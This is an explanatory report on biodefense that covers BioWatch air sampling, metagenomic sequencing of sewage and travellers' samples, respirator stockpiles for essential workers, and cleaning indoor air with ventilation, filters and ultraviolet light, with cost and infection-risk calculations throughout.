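There are two main ways to get that warning. BioWatch, a US network of air samplers, tests for a short list of agents that an attacker might spray over a city. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as a bottle of sewage, and software then searches the results for anything dangerous or unfamiliar.

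### How BioWatch works

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up BioWatch in 2003, after anthrax letters infected 22 people and killed five in 2001. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how DHS rushed samplers into 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days of the president's announcement, using equipment adapted from other air monitoring. The network now has more than 600 samplers in over 30 areas, where about a third of Americans live.

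Each sampler draws air through a filter for 24 hours. A technician takes the filter to a public health laboratory, which tests it by polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method that copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. The laboratory starts with one test for each agent. If any test is positive, the laboratory runs several more that target other parts of that agent's DNA. If those are positive too, it declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result", and local and federal officials discuss whether the public is in danger.

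DHS's summary *BioWatch* (2026) puts the time from collecting a filter to a confirmed result at 8 to 12 hours. But the filter may have caught the agent almost a day before collection, so GAO counts up to 36 hours from capture to result. That could be too slow for anthrax. A 2012 analysis cited in DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026* found that many victims could be critically ill within two days, so a 36-hour delay might leave half a day to distribute antibiotics. Collecting the filters twice a day instead of once would cut the longest delay by 12 hours but double the number of collections.

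BioWatch costs about $89 million a year and tests 235,000 filters, which works out at roughly $380 a filter, including training and exercises.

### 149 alarms and no attack

From 2003 to 2014 BioWatch declared 149 positive results, about one a month. None came from an attack or pointed to a threat to public health. The usual explanation is that some of the agents occur naturally in parts of the United States. DHS officials maintained that these were not false positives because the samplers had detected something real. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, called them false positives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). The disagreement makes little difference to a mayor deciding whether to close the underground. The false alarms became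 less frequent after 2013.

More seriously, GAO found that DHS could not show that BioWatch would detect an attack. Officials said the system could detect an attack big enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had never specified how sensitive it must be to do that. DHS could not release live anthrax over a city as a test, so it relied on tests in sealed chambers, tests with harmless substitutes, and computer models. No study had combined the test results with the models to estimate the chance of detection.

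DHS now says that military and national laboratories have validated the system and that its warnings could reduce casualties by a third and deaths by as much as half. These figures are estimates, since there has been no attack to measure, and they depend on how fast officials respond, which GAO noted is largely outside DHS's control.

Whether this is worth the money depends mainly on how likely an attack is. Suppose an attack on a covered city would kill 2,000 people without BioWatch and 1,000 with it. Twenty years of BioWatch costs about $1.8 billion, so each life saved costs $1.8 million if one such attack is certain in that time, and an expected $18 million if the chance is one in ten. In 2011 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found considerable uncertainty about both the likelihood and the size of a biological attack.

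BioWatch also has gaps. In 2021 the DHS Office of Inspector General criticised it for having equipment in only 22 states. The same review found that it tested for just 6 of 14 known threat agents and that vandalism, tampering or theft had prevented the collection of 13 samples, according to WaterISAC's *Biological Threat Agent Detection System Gaps Leave U.S. at Risk*. The short list of agents is harder to defend than the limited number of states. An attacker who wants many victims is likely to choose a big city, so covering more states would not necessarily help much.

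### Two failed replacements

DHS has twice tried to replace the filters with something faster. The first attempt, Generation 3, was a "lab in a box" that would collect and analyse air without a technician and give a result within six hours. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that it would cost an estimated $3.1 billion over its first five years, compared with about $1 billion spent on the existing system in total up to then. DHS cancelled Generation 3 in 2014, after difficulties in testing and an analysis that found too little benefit for the cost.

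The second attempt, BD21, was to use sensors that react to biological particles in the air. GAO's *Biodefense* warned that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce a similar signal. In tests cited by a congressional committee in 2019, the technology detected a simulated virus in 8 of 168 attempts, according to HSToday. DHS later put the programme on hold, as Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reported.

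So the daily filters remain, but this year Congress broke up the DHS office that ran BioWatch and moved the office's work to other parts of the department. BioWatch went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, expects the office's former work to lose influence because a coordinator has replaced an assistant secretary. The government evidently intends to keep BioWatch, since DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) offered $35 million for field operations under agreements that could run until July 2031.

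### Sequencing without a list

A PCR test can find only what it was designed to detect. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* gives the example of mpox clade Ib, a new strain whose outbreak began in September 2023. Scientists identified the strain in January 2024, and the first validated PCR test for it appeared that August. BioWatch would probably also miss a contagious virus that arrived in one infected passenger, because it monitors the air for a cloud of some agent.

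Metagenomic sequencing doesn't need a list of pathogens to look for. Sewage is the cheapest sample per person because one bottle can represent a whole city, including people who never see a doctor. Nasal swabs contain far more of a respiratory virus, but someone has to persuade each person to give one. Aircraft waste is a compromise between the two that covers long-distance travellers.

In the laboratory, technicians extract the genetic material and usually concentrate the viruses. A sequencing machine then reads hundreds of millions or billions of short fragments, called reads. Software removes the ordinary material and searches the rest in several ways:

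- It compares reads with the genomes of known pathogens.
- It looks for reads in which a known virus's sequence suddenly gives way to something else, a possible sign of genetic engineering.
- It tracks sequences over successive samples to see whether any of them is growing steadily.

The first two methods can work on a single sample, but tracking growth requires many. *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth* notes that tracking growth is also more prone to error when the people and other sources contributing to the sewage change. When the software flags a read, it can piece together neighbouring fragments to show where the read came from. An analyst then decides whether to contact the health department.

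### How many people are infected when the alarm comes

The basic calculation is simple:

expected reads = total reads × the pathogen's share of the genetic material

Estimating a virus's share of the sequencing reads is the difficult part. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, compared sequencing data with infection records for 11 viruses to estimate each one's share when 1% of the population was infected. Planners can use these estimates to work out how much sequencing they need to detect an outbreak of a given size.

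In a hypothetical outbreak, all the sewage from a city of one million people flows to one plant. The virus makes up one read in ten million when 1% of people are infected, and an alarm requires ten viral reads. A sample of one billion reads would contain 100 from the virus when 10,000 people are infected, and ten when 1,000 are infected.

But the alarm comes later than that. If the plant samples weekly, the virus spreads for an average of 3.5 days before the next sample. If the laboratory then needs seven days and infections double every three days, they double 3.5 more times during the total delay of 10.5 days. By the time of the alarm, about 11,300 people are infected.

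| Reads per sample | Sampling | Days from sample to alarm | People infected at the alarm | Sequencing cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Weekly | 7 | 11,300 | $52,000 |
| 1 billion | Weekly | 3 | 4,500 | $52,000 |
| 1 billion | Daily | 7 | 5,700 | $365,000 |
| 10 billion | Weekly | 7 | 1,100 | $520,000 |
| 10 billion | Daily | 3 | 220 | $3.65 million |

The costs assume $1,000 per billion reads, close to the price given by the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a sequencing project now called SecureBio Detection. They leave out staff, transport and the extra expense of a faster laboratory. Even so, the table suggests that speeding up the laboratory is a better first purchase than daily sampling. Deeper sequencing is also a better buy. For $365,000, the city could sequence seven billion reads once a week and get its alarm at about 1,600 infections, compared with 5,700 for daily sampling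 if analysts don't combine the daily samples.

A share of one in ten million is plausible for the virus that causes COVID-19, but influenza's may be ten to a hundred times smaller. If the share is a tenth as large, the number of people infected is ten times higher throughout the table. Estimates of the share for a single virus have also differed up to a thousandfold between studies, so the table is a better guide to which improvements matter than to how many people would be infected.

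Engineered viruses can be even harder to detect. If a virus has one artificial join in its genome, perhaps only one in a hundred of its reads will cross that join. In the example, one billion reads would contain just one such read when 10,000 people are infected. An analyst might investigate based on one read, but would want more before raising a citywide alarm.

The number of people swabbed limits how well swabbing can detect an outbreak. If one person in 1,000 is infected, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 63% chance of including at least one infected person, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. The laboratory must then detect that person's virus in the pooled sample.

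Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. When infections double every three days, they increase about tenfold in ten days (2^(10/3) ≈ 10), so an alarm raised ten days earlier catches the outbreak at about a tenth of the infections. When infections double every ten days, detecting the outbreak ten days earlier only halves the number.

### What sequencing has found so far

The largest American effort is CASPER, a coalition of university laboratories, a national laboratory and SecureBio, a non-profit in Massachusetts. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples that CASPER collected from 27 sites over two years. The coalition typically sequences about a billion read pairs per sample.

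Its most impressive find was a single case of measles in a sewage system serving more than a million people. By March, SecureBio (2026) had counted 21 measles detections. The fastest warning reached a local health partner seven days after sampling, and SecureBio hopes to cut that to five days and eventually three. Lungfish (2026), a research group that shares its data with health departments, said it found measles in the sewage of two states before doctors reported any cases there.

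These results show that sequencing can detect very small outbreaks, but not how reliably it does so. SecureBio acknowledges that measuring reliability would require knowing how many measles cases its sites missed. Measles is also a known virus that PCR could have targeted, and finding a new pathogen would be a harder test of sequencing.

The closest thing so far to a real test of detecting engineered viruses came in 2025, when the software flagged a cytomegalovirus, a common human virus, joined to a synthetic sequence. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) concluded that a laboratory working on a vaccine had most likely thrown it away, so the method worked even though the cause was harmless. Such finds will become more common as more laboratories engineer viruses, and analysts will need a quick way to ask local laboratories what they have been making.

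SecureBio also collects nasal swabs in busy public places in Boston. By March it had more than 16,000 swabs, in which it had found four seasonal coronaviruses and more than a dozen types of rhinovirus, the usual cause of colds.

Philanthropists pay for most of this work. The largest part of one grant, $3.03 million, went towards three large sequencing runs a week, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025).

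### Travellers and hospital patients

The CDC already has many of the samples it would need for metagenomic sequencing. Its traveller surveillance programme collects swabs and aircraft waste from thousands of international passengers each week, and its national wastewater system covers more than 100 million people. But *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, a 2025 proposal by Grimm, a researcher at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, says the CDC is funded only to test for specific pathogens.

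Grimm would add sequencing to what the CDC collects:

| Source of samples | Yearly cost | Expected point of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Nasal swabs at 20 airports | $44 million | Before 0.015% of air travellers are infected |
| Aircraft waste at six airports | $10 million | Before 0.04% of travellers are infected |
| Patients' samples that test negative for known pathogens | $26 million | No figure, but suited to diseases that make people ill quickly |

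The $80 million total is a little less than the cost of BioWatch. The detection figures come from simulations, and Grimm belongs to the group that would probably help build the system, so a government should test the figures at a few airports before paying for twenty. Sampling aircraft waste looks like the best way to start. It costs less than a quarter as much as the swabs, and early work by SecureBio, the CDC and the company Ginkgo found that human viruses made up a much larger share of the sequencing reads from aircraft waste than from city sewage. The National Academies' *Increasing the Utility of Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2024) also recommends airports as promising places for routine monitoring, partly because monitoring there can catch a pathogen that emerged abroad.

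Britain has focused more on hospitals. The UK Health Security Agency's pilot network, mSCAPE, pools metagenomic data from NHS patients' samples. A sick patient's sample contains far more of the pathogen than sewage does, and doctors can isolate the patient at once. But hospitals see only people ill enough to come in, so the warning arrives later.

### Finding a few reads among billions

Most of the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria, and most of the viruses there infect bacteria or plants. *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses*, a 2023 study, found that untargeted sequencing of wastewater was not sensitive enough to track human viruses. Capturing the genetic material of chosen viruses first worked much better, but that again requires a list of viruses to look for. CASPER's measles detections show that deeper sequencing with better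 sample preparation can partly overcome the low sensitivity of untargeted sequencing.

The software also produces false flags, and somebody has to check each one. If it is wrong about only one read in ten million, a sample of a billion reads produces 100 false flags. That is as many as the genuine reads in the earlier example when 1% of the city is infected.

SecureBio already uses leading AI models to review flagged reads, giving them a tool for searching genetic databases and written rules for judging the results. The models settle the clear cases, which has reduced the work for human reviewers by about 80%. That saving matters more as sequencing grows, because expert time is harder to increase than the number of reads.

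Grimm hopes AI will also detect threats that match nothing in the databases. One model would pick out a few hundred unusual reads from billions, and another would predict the shape of the protein each one encodes. An AI agent might then flag a protein that resembles the part of the influenza virus that attaches to human cells, even if its genetic sequence is unfamiliar. This could catch an AI-designed virus with no obvious join between natural and artificial parts, which the current software would probably miss.

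A typical read of 150 letters encodes at most 50 of a protein's building blocks, while the influenza protein has more than 500, so software would usually have to join many reads to predict the shape well. Early in an outbreak there may be only a few reads from the virus, and if the sample yields none, better AI cannot help.

### Slow viruses and privacy

Sequencing could help most with a virus that spreads for months or, like HIV, years before it causes symptoms, because doctors would have nothing to notice. Such a virus is also hard to detect from its growth. A virus that doubles every three days becomes five times as common in a week, while one that doubles every month increases by only 18%, which ordinary variation between sewage samples could easily hide. To detect a slow-spreading virus, analysts would have to recognise its sequence or collect consistent samples from the same places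 for many months.

Privacy is less of a problem with city sewage than with most health data, since each sample mixes waste from many thousands of people. But sequencing everything in a sample means reading human DNA too, and CASPER publishes much of its data. Grimm proposes federal guidance on removing human material before anyone uploads the results.

Small sites need more care to protect privacy. CASPER samples individual hospitals in New York, and the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) describes weekly sequencing from US military facilities. At a site downstream from an international airport, SecureBio identified a mumps vaccine strain that American doctors do not use, which suggested that somebody had been vaccinated abroad shortly before flying in. A result that specific doesn't identify anyone in a city, but it might in a small building. Publishing results only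 for sites above a minimum population would remove most of the risk while still letting health officials see the unpublished results.

### When nobody acts on the alarm

An alarm at 1,000 infections is no better than one at 10,000 if officials spend ten days deciding whether to believe it. BioWatch has a procedure for making that decision, with local committees, conference calls and more than 100 exercises a year. Sequencing programmes have less established procedure to build on. Lungfish says its measles warnings gave officials time to encourage vaccination, but it doesn't report how many people were vaccinated as a result or whether the outbreaks were smaller.

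A health department is more likely to act on a suspicious result if the first steps cost little. It could take another sample the same day, sequence it more deeply and check nearby sites. If the signal persists, laboratories can design a PCR test for the new sequence, which they can afford to use much more widely than sequencing. SecureBio is working on ways to design these tests faster, since the one for the new mpox strain took about seven months.

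More disruptive measures, such as closing schools, need stronger evidence, and officials will reasonably hesitate to order them based on a few sequencing reads. Agreeing in advance what evidence would justify each step would save time, and an exercise could measure how much. A government that buys $80 million of sequencing without paying for that preparation may not respond to an outbreak any sooner, even if it detects the outbreak early.

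## Respirators for essential workers

If sequencing reveals an unknown virus in a city's sewage, nobody will have a vaccine or drug for it yet. Many people could stay at home, but the staff of power stations, water plants, food warehouses and hospitals would have to keep going to work. A respirator could protect them from the first day, because it filters particles from the air whatever they contain.

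People with a respiratory infection breathe out droplets that carry the pathogen. The filter in a respirator is a mat of fine fibres. Larger particles are too heavy to follow the air as it bends around a fibre, so they hit it and stick. The smallest ones jitter about until they touch a fibre, and an electric charge on the fibres pulls in many of the medium-sized particles. A virus with proteins redesigned to defeat existing vaccines would still have to travel in particles that a filter catches.

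### Filtration and fit

A respirator works only if the air the wearer breathes in goes through the filter. *Elastomeric Respirators for COVID-19* explains that surgical masks fit loosely, so air also passes around the edges. A disposable N95 respirator seals against the face, and its filter must stop at least 95% of particles of roughly the hardest size to catch. FFP2 is the nearest European equivalent, with a minimum of 94%. An elastomeric respirator has replaceable filters and a rubbery facepiece that the wearer can clean and reuse. A powered respirator uses a fan to blow filtered air into a mask or hood. A loose hood suits people with beards, which break the seal of a tight mask.

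The usual measure of performance is a ratio:

protection factor = concentration outside ÷ concentration inside

If a respirator's filter lets through 5% of particles and 5% of the air leaks in around the edges, about a tenth of the particles reach the wearer, so the protection factor is about 10. A perfect filter would raise it to 20. But if the leak grew to 20%, even a perfect filter would give a factor of only 5.

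The US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, publishes an "assigned protection factor" for each class of respirator. Its *Assigned Protection Factors for the Revised Respiratory Protection Standard* (2009) defines this as the protection to expect when the employer trains staff, tests the fit on each person and maintains the equipment.

| Type of respirator | Assigned protection factor |
|---|---|
| Disposable N95 | 10 |
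| Elastomeric half-mask | 10 |
| Elastomeric mask covering the whole face | 50 |
| Powered, with a loose hood | 25, or 1,000 if the maker has test results to support it |
| Powered, with a tight mask covering the whole face | 1,000 |

Britain also gives FFP2 respirators a factor of 10. Surgical masks have no assigned factor because they are not respirators. *Filtration Efficiency of Hospital Face Mask Alternatives*, a 2020 laboratory study by Sickbert-Bennett and colleagues, measured salt particles inside masks while volunteers wore them. A surgical mask with ear loops kept out 38% of the particles and one with ties kept out about 72%, which correspond to factors of 1.6 and 3.5. Well-fitted N95s kept out more than 95%.

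To pass OSHA's quantitative fit test, a half-mask wearer must reach a fit factor of 100, ten times the mask's assigned protection factor. The margin allows for bending, talking and sweating during a shift. Employers must repeat the test every year.

Disposable and elastomeric half-masks have the same official protection factor, but supporters of elastomerics think they protect better in practice. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus et al., 2024) reports on a meeting at which a speaker presented models of several pandemic scenarios and concluded that elastomerics do better because they leak less at the sides. Participants added that a good fit is easier to get with an elastomeric but may be hard to keep in workplaces without specialist support, which is where most essential workers are.

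### From dose to infection

A simple formula connects the amount of pathogen that a person inhales with the chance of infection:

chance of infection = 1 − e^(−dose)

A dose of 1 is the amount that infects 63% of people. The formula assumes that each particle has its own small chance of starting an infection, which is a fair approximation for many pathogens. A respirator with a protection factor of 10 cuts a dose of 1 to 0.1, which lowers the chance of infection from 63% to about 10%.

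The benefit is smaller at very high doses. At a dose of 10, almost everybody without protection catches the disease. A protection factor of 10 only reduces the risk to 63%, while a factor of 50 reduces it to 18%. In the models that Walker and colleagues describe, a well-fitting N95 similarly protected people adequately except when they shared a workspace for long periods. Those conditions are much like the ones in a power station's control room.

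The benefit of a respirator shrinks quickly as the worker spends more time with it off. The next table shows the chance of infection for a worker who, without protection, would inhale a dose of 1 spread evenly over the shift.

| Share of the shift worn | Factor 10 | Factor 50 | Factor 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 17% | 11% | 10% |
| 75% | 28% | 23% | 22% |
| 50% | 42% | 40% | 39% |

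A worker who removes the best respirator for a tenth of the shift is no safer than one who wears an ordinary half-mask throughout. A government choosing what to buy should therefore give comfort a lot of weight, since a half-mask worn for 90% of the shift protects better than a full-face mask worn for 75% of it.

### What the trials tested

Hospital trials have produced less impressive results than these calculations. In *N95 Respirators vs Medical Masks for Preventing Influenza*, Radonovich and colleagues (2019) assigned 2,862 American health workers to wear either N95s or surgical masks near patients with respiratory illness. Over four flu seasons, laboratory tests confirmed flu in 8.2% of the N95 group and 7.2% of the surgical-mask group per season, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Loeb and colleagues (2022) ran a similar trial, *Medical Masks Versus N95 Respirators for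 Preventing COVID-19*, with 1,009 health workers in four countries. Of those assigned N95s, 9.3% caught COVID-19, compared with 10.5% of those assigned surgical masks. The trial was too small to exclude either a sizeable benefit from N95s or a modest disadvantage.

These trials compared two kinds of protection that staff used for only part of the day, and staff could also catch the virus in the canteen or at home. Suppose a worker's total dose over a season would be 0.1 without protection, with 30% of it inhaled at the bedside. If surgical masks cut the bedside dose by a factor of 2 and N95s by a factor of 10, about 8.1% of workers with surgical masks and 7.0% of those with N95s would become infected. Radonovich's trial had roughly 2,600 worker-seasons in each group, which is few enough that it would miss such a difference more often than not.

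A trial of 1,669 hospital staff in Beijing came closer to testing constant wear. *A Randomized Clinical Trial of Three Options for N95 Respirators and Medical Masks in Health Workers* (MacIntyre et al., 2013) reports that respiratory illness affected 17% of those in surgical masks, 12% of those who wore N95s only for risky tasks, and 7% of those who wore N95s for the whole shift. The dose formula predicts this pattern. But the trial found no clear difference in laboratory-confirmed viral infections, and staff knew what they were wearing, which may have affected the symptoms they reported.

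Community trials mostly test the effect of advising people to wear masks. In Denmark, Bundgaard and colleagues (2020) gave surgical masks to about half of 6,000 adults and recommended wearing them outside the home. Only 46% of that group said they had fully followed the recommendation. Infection rates were 1.8% with the advice and 2.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Impact of Community Masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck et al., 2022) reports a trial of mask promotion in Bangladeshi villages, with more than 340,000 adults. Mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%. More than half of the adults in the villages where masks were promoted still wore none, so wearing one probably reduced infections by a good deal more than 9%.

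Trials like these are the right evidence for a health minister deciding whether to recommend masks to the public. They are much less informative about a water plant whose manager can hand out fitted respirators and check that people wear them. None of the five trials tested elastomeric respirators. The case for stockpiling those rests on leakage measurements and the dose formula, so it has strong support from physics but weaker evidence about how people behave.

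### One reusable respirator for each critical worker

*Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, a Federation of American Scientists memo for the administration that took office in 2025, proposes requiring federal agencies, and infrastructure operators that take federal emergency-preparedness money, to keep at least one reusable respirator for every critical employee. They could use the same federal money to buy the respirators. A workplace-safety rule would cover other critical employers. A company could store the respirators itself, pay a distributor to hold them, or buy an option on a manufacturer's future output, although relying on an option risks leaving staff exposed until delivery.

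The United States has about 50 million essential workers, according to the memo. Walker and colleagues cite an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that 58 million elastomeric respirators would protect them for 150 days, allowing for loss and damage. Using disposable respirators instead would require a very large stockpile.

| | Disposable N95s | Elastomeric half-masks |
|---|---|---|
| Number needed for 150 days | 7.5 billion, at one per worker per day | 58 million |
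| Price each | About $1 | $20–40 |
| Total price | About $7.5 billion | $1.2–2.3 billion |
| Shelf life | 5 years | 10 years for the facepiece, 5 for the filters |

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the elastomerics would also take up 1.5% of the warehouse space. As early as 2008, OSHA suggested that employers stock either 480 N95s per health worker, for about $240, or one elastomeric with three filters, for $40, according to Relias Media's *OSHA proposes a formula for pandemic stockpiles*.

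Some workers cannot wear a tight-fitting mask. Gryphon Scientific recommended that powered respirators make up a tenth of the stock. The National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019) priced them at $500 to $800 each. Supplying 5 million workers would cost $2.5 billion to $4 billion, more than elastomeric half-masks for the other 45 million. A cheaper powered design could therefore save more than any discount on half-masks. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, by two staff members of the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity, argues that no part of the federal research budget is dedicated to next-generation respirators, because the agencies that fund advanced development concentrate on drugs and vaccines.

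The Federation of American Scientists estimates that respirators would cost employers about $3 per worker per year, and that one infected employee costs them $340 a day. It also gives a 4% to 11% or greater chance of a severe pandemic in the next 20 years. Over that time an employer would spend $60 per worker. At a 4% chance, the respirators would have to save $1,500 per worker during the pandemic to break even, which is the cost of between four and five days' absence. At 11%, preventing fewer than two days' absence would be enough. This calculation excludes deaths and the losses to everyone else if the electricity fails. Those wider losses are the main reason for the government to be involved.

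The $3 figure appears to cover little beyond the facepiece. Replacing the filters after five years would add to the cost, and annual fit tests and medical checks could easily cost more than the respirator. The memo recommends that OSHA say in advance which of these rules it would relax in an emergency. That would get respirators to people quickly, but the assigned protection factor of 10 applies only where employers follow the rules. Nobody seems to know how much protection a warehouse worker would get from an elastomeric respirator after watching a five-minute video. A government should test this with a few hundred volunteers and a fit-testing machine before it buys 58 million respirators.

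### What the official stockpiles hold

The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency drugs and equipment, sent out more than 85 million N95s during the 2009 flu pandemic, according to the National Academies. It largely failed to replace them. GAO found that from 2015 to 2019 the health department made no commitments of more than $1 million to buy protective equipment for the stockpile.

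| Date | N95s in the federal stockpile |
|---|---|
| December 2019 | 12.6 million |
| October 2020 | 107 million |
| February 2021 | 307 million |
| February 2022 | 626 million |

In December 2019 the federal stockpile held one respirator for every four essential workers. *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty* (Biesecker, 2020) reported that by April 2020 the health department was sending out the last of its protective equipment. The 626 million respirators in stock in 2022 were more than twice the official goal, but at one a day they would have lasted 50 million workers less than two weeks.

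There is no public count for 2026. The current *Inventory Overview* from ASPR, the part of the health department that runs the stockpile, lists protective equipment but gives no quantities. N95s typically last five years, so many of those bought in 2020 and 2021 have probably expired. In its 2027 budget request, ASPR (2026) says that closing two warehouses that had held protective equipment and one for ultra-cold products freed almost $38 million in 2025 for other priorities.

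The federal government now expects states to stockpile ordinary supplies such as masks, while it concentrates on specialised drugs and vaccines that nobody else stocks. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) acknowledges that states receive no dedicated federal funding for these stockpiles. Their experience in the pandemic also gives them little reason to spend their own money. PBS's *States trash masks and pandemic gear as huge stockpiles linger and expire* reports that states spent more than $7 billion on protective equipment, ventilators and other devices in a few months of 2020. LAist's *States are trashing troves of masks and protective gear* reports that Ohio later auctioned 393,000 gowns for $2,451 and threw away another 7.2 million.

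Millions of N95s in Canada's national stockpile expired before the COVID-19 pandemic and were not replaced, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2025). On 29 October 2026 the Auditor General of Canada again reported weaknesses in how the public health agency manages the stockpile.

Expiry dates are a problem for any stockpile, and ASPR told GAO that it had no legal power to sell stock to hospitals before it expired. Old respirators may still work, but they need testing. From 2017, federal researchers collected about 4,000 N95s from ten stockpile sites and found that some differed substantially from the same kinds of product on the open market, according to AIHA's *NIOSH Tests Effects of Stockpiling Respirators on Fit, Strap Elasticity* (2021). Reusable respirators reduce the problem because the facepiece lasts ten years. Employers who used them for wildfire smoke or a bad flu season would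 also notice perished straps well before a pandemic.

### Would workers wear them?

Reusable respirators are standard equipment in manufacturing, but hospitals have been slow to adopt them. Walker and colleagues conclude that acceptance is no obstacle, citing a 2016 survey of 1,152 health workers who preferred reusable elastomeric respirators to N95s in high-risk situations. This conclusion is too optimistic, because the research came from medical systems that had already adopted reusable respirators. In a larger 2021 survey, only about half of health workers preferred a reusable type.

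Their most common complaint about elastomerics was that they make it hard to communicate. Muffled instructions are a problem in both operating theatres and control rooms. Some models have a thin panel that carries the voice, or a clear front that shows the lips. Powered hoods have noisy fans and batteries that need charging. *As H1N1 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals turn to reusables* quotes $130 for a battery and $900 for a charger. Cleaning is another burden, though the Federation of American Scientists says early results from federal tests show that staff can disinfect elastomerics safely. Many older models also let the wearer's breath out unfiltered, so an infected worker could still infect colleagues, but newer ones filter it.

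### Exposure at home and other routes

Workers can also be infected at home. If a worker would inhale 60% of a dose of 1 at work and 40% at home, a perfectly worn half-mask at work cuts the chance of infection from 63% to 37%, rather than to the 10% in the earlier example. Supplying the family with respirators would help with shopping and travel, but people take them off to eat and sleep. Cleaner indoor air has an advantage here because it protects people without any action on their part. A respirator at work still helps the household, since a worker who avoids infection at work cannot bring it home.

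Respirators also protect only people who are wearing them when the pathogen arrives. If an attacker sprayed anthrax over a city without warning, people would breathe it in long before BioWatch's samplers produced a result, so stored respirators would not protect them. Respirators are much better suited to a contagious disease, because most infections would happen after the outbreak was detected. They do nothing against a pathogen that spreads through food, water or insect bites, and a half-mask leaves the eyes exposed. Particle filters do not stop poisonous gases, so a stockpile bought for pandemics would be of little use in most chemical attacks unless it also included the right cartridges.

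## Cleaning indoor air: ventilation, filters and germicidal light

Cleaner indoor air, unlike a respirator, protects people who don't yet know that an outbreak has begun. Building managers can bring in outdoor air, filter indoor air, or inactivate airborne pathogens with ultraviolet light or a chemical vapour.

### How infection builds up in a room

The smallest particles that an infected person breathes out can float for hours. They build up in a room until they leave the air as fast as the person breathes them out. Supplying more clean air lowers the concentration at which this happens.

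Engineers measure the supply of clean air in air changes per hour, the volume supplied in an hour divided by the volume of the room. Filters and lamps bring in no outdoor air, so engineers rate them in equivalent air changes per hour, the number of hourly changes of pathogen-free air that would lower the concentration of live pathogens by the same amount. The rating depends on the room's volume, so a unit that cleans 510 m³ of air an hour adds ten equivalent air changes per hour in a 51 m³ bedroom and 1.7 in a 300 m³ classroom.

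The Wells–Riley equation converts clean air into a risk of infection:

P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

- P is the chance that a susceptible person in the room becomes infected.
- I is the number of infectious people.
- q is the number of quanta each of them emits per hour. One quantum is the dose that infects 63% of people, the same as a dose of 1 in the respirator calculations.
- p is the air that each person breathes, in cubic metres per hour.
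- t is the time they spend there, in hours.
- Q is the clean air supplied, in cubic metres per hour.

Suppose one infectious person in the 300 m³ classroom emits 25 quanta an hour, and the others each breathe 0.5 m³ an hour for two hours. At 2 air changes an hour, Q is 600, and each person's risk is about 4.1%. Adding 10 equivalent changes raises Q to 3,600 and cuts the risk to about 0.7%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a pathogen that spreads twenty times as readily.

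| Total air changes per hour | Risk at 25 quanta an hour | Risk at 500 quanta an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1% | 57% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 34% |
| 12 | 0.7% | 13% |
| 37 | 0.2% | 4.4% |

Ordinary improvements to ventilation and filtration are too weak for the worst pathogens. In *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025) cite a model of measles among unvaccinated schoolchildren. In the model, even with better ventilation, HEPA filters and large portable cleaners combined, these children still faced 30 times the risk of vaccinated children in ordinary classrooms.

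The equation assumes that the air is well mixed, that the person emits quanta at a constant rate, and that the concentration has already levelled off. If the infectious person arrives with everyone else, the first half-hour is safer, and the 4.1% falls to about 3.1%. The mixing assumption matters more, because two people talking face to face share air before any filter or lamp can act on it. The risk at close range is therefore higher than the equation predicts, and cleaning the room's air reduces it less.

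### What each method does

Opening windows can ventilate a building very well. Lerner and colleagues cite measurements in eight hospitals where open windows and doors gave a median of 28 air changes an hour, more than twice the usual level in high-risk hospital rooms. But all that air must be heated or cooled, and many newer offices have windows that don't open. If an attacker has released the agent outside, open windows would also let it in, so the building needs filters on its air intake, as military shelters have.

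Filters catch particles the way a respirator does. A HEPA filter stops 99.97% of particles at about the size that is hardest to catch, so the rate of cleaning is limited by how much air the fan can push through the filter. Most central ventilation systems have fans too weak for such dense filters. Portable units have their own fans, and volunteers build effective units for under $100 by taping four or five ordinary filters to a box fan.

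Upper-room ultraviolet uses mercury lamps that emit light at 254 nanometres, which damages a pathogen's genetic material. The light also burns skin and eyes, so installers put the lamps high on the walls and shield them to keep the beam near the ceiling. Warm air rising from people's bodies, or a fan, carries pathogens up into the beam. In real hospital rooms, such lamps were as effective against tuberculosis as 24 air changes an hour.

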